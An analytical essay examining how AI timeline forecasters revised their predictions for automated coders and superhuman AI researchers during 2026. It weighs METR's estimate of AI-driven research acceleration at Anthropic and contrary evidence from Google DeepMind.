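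A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change mattered. Going from an 80 percent horizon of one hour to one of three work-years takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one work-year shortens this to 44 months. The new doubling time, which rests largely on measurement, therefore removes 19 months, and the lower requirement, which rests on Kokotajlo's impression of one model, removes six more. With the old doubling time, the lower requirement would have removed almost nine months.

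Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding product had reached \$2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release, and some AI company researchers they respected still expected automated research sooner than they did. They gave these researchers' predictions only a little weight because many other researchers predicted later dates.

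### August 2026

By August, the group no longer wanted a single trend to set the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two large weaknesses of time horizons: nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed about how much the trend should accelerate. The update added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies).

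An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. If the uplift is now $U_0$, an Automated Coder requires $U^*$ and the excess doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

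| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Requirement of 32 | September 2028 |

The choice of target matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas raising a required time horizon from one month to 100 years would add more than three years at four months per doubling. But a forecaster using uplift has to know how much AI helps today, and the available estimates imply forecasts 31 months apart. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey.

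The doubling time also relied on estimates from Anthropic's staff. These had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in the meantime, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They acknowledged that employees might exaggerate, but the trend would still hold if employees always exaggerated by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of this kind, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and past research in which people had struggled to give calibrated answers.

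For the revenue version, the forecasters related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Growth figures also need care here, because combined growth speeds up as a faster-growing company's share rises, even if no company's own growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined growth of frontier companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026 to date. Anthropic's share was rising over this period, as it had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

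Each forecaster weighted the three versions, and the model combined the versions in a linear pool. The forecasters put the most weight on coding uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three versions gave basically the same date "independently", and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than that suggests, because he had guessed the inputs for all three himself and they share the rest of the model, including its projections of compute and of AI's effect on research. An error in those projections would shift all three dates in the same direction.

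Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60 percent. Lifland again moved his date later, and Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier. The final medians had changed as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | |
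| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group had not made this assumption clear before, so part of the difference between the rows could come from a change in the question.

The medians also don't show how much the three still disagreed about late dates. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

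### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x.

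The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

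Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is the figure the AI Futures Project used. It changes a good deal with the two estimates behind it:

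| Overall acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

For overall progress to speed up 1.7-fold, researchers' labor must speed up much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before for the total to roughly double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra arrived at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

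The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it seems, because it depends on labor's share of research progress, which nobody has measured well. Suppose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If labor accounts for half of research progress, it has to speed up about 6 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The speedup needed is about 16 times if labor's share is a third, and about 4 times if it is two-thirds. The staff's 12 could therefore fit several values of METR's estimate.

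### The November forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded within five days. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. All the authors now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They had used several methods, and named METR's assessment as the largest single influence:

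| Method | Date of a SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended at the recent rate | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Uplift to research labor, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff's own reports |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures |
| Research uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate, plus staff reports for the later date |
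| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | An assumption that AI can speed up its own software progress without more compute |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The filtered model keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate. It gives an earlier date than the simple extrapolation of research taste because it lets AI speed up research more as the AI improves. The simulations it keeps also usually start with better research taste, typically that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a match to a 1.2-fold speedup in May makes the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the simulations that reached 1.7.

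Filtering treats an uncertain estimate as nearly exact. Suppose a forecaster accepts the original 4 percent probability that the true speedup is at least 1.7, and thinks METR's findings are five times as likely if the speedup is that large as if it is smaller. She should then raise the probability to about 17 percent. To raise it to 50 percent, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely. Lifland and colleagues could answer that the 4 percent was a mistake, and they did look for errors in the model, without reaching strong conclusions. But if the model was wrong, the simulations that pass the filter may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, which makes their dates after November hard to trust.

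Davidson's toy model depends on a similar choice. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without extra compute. In the December model, a closely related condition had only a 38 percent chance of holding, so the one-year prediction is useful as a scenario but not as a median forecast.

Forecasting TED-AI requires a further step, from AI research to all other white-collar work. In December, the AI Futures Project had described its model's conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough. Some evidence also pointed to a gap between the two. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation.

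### How much independent support remains

Four of the six dates depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff, and a fifth depends on a chart that Anthropic released. METR is outside Anthropic, but its estimate uses Anthropic's data. If the errors in the six dates had a correlation of 0.8, the dates together would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent forecasts, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 would be only slightly stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

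Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For example, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the supporting evidence is not public. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who adopts the 80 percent is mostly deferring to METR's judgment, so the weight they give it should depend on how much they trust that judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

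Anthropic's own statements offer some support, though they again rely on the same data. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a larger figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would have little to gain from a public figure that sounded lower than its private one, so this counts slightly against the suspicion of hype.

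METR's tests of public models are a more useful check because they don't depend on Anthropic's index. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in skills relevant to AI research. But the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.7 months measured between February and November 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled after October 2025, and the leading public models reflect this, the doubling time should have fallen towards two months. The comparison doesn't confirm an acceleration, but it can't rule one out either, since METR had changed its tasks, the newest horizons are imprecise, and a trend fitted over a long period would partly hide a recent change.

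Skeptics also questioned what the internal figures mean. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa tried to infer researchers' uplift from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced, though others at METR disagreed with his analysis. If staff spent half their time coding and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. A larger increase must mean that AI also helps with the other work, or that staff now write code they once would have thought not worth the effort. One reader described the second possibility as a team testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

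The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also argues that much of the evidence had been available for months, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. On that view, the large November revision partly corrected August forecasts that had given the companies' statements too little weight.

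### Google DeepMind's figures

The best contrary evidence from another company comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026, it reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

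That model scored 166 on Epoch AI's public index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but below Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that saw no acceleration from AI had therefore nearly kept up with one whose pace had supposedly doubled. Heavy spending on compute could explain this, or a lag between Anthropic's internal and public models.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. Recursive self-improvement here means AI helping researchers build its successors. This sounds different from the October statement, and something may have changed since then, but the two don't have to conflict. Suppose that keeping the index rising steadily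 takes twice as much research effort each year, and the number of researchers grows by half. AI would then have to make each researcher a third more productive every year just to maintain the old pace, so it could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up.

Google's steady index is a good reason to doubt that every leading company has accelerated as METR thinks Anthropic has. It matters less for predicting when the first SAR will arrive, because only one company has to build it. If METR is right about Anthropic, slower progress at Google would not delay that date.
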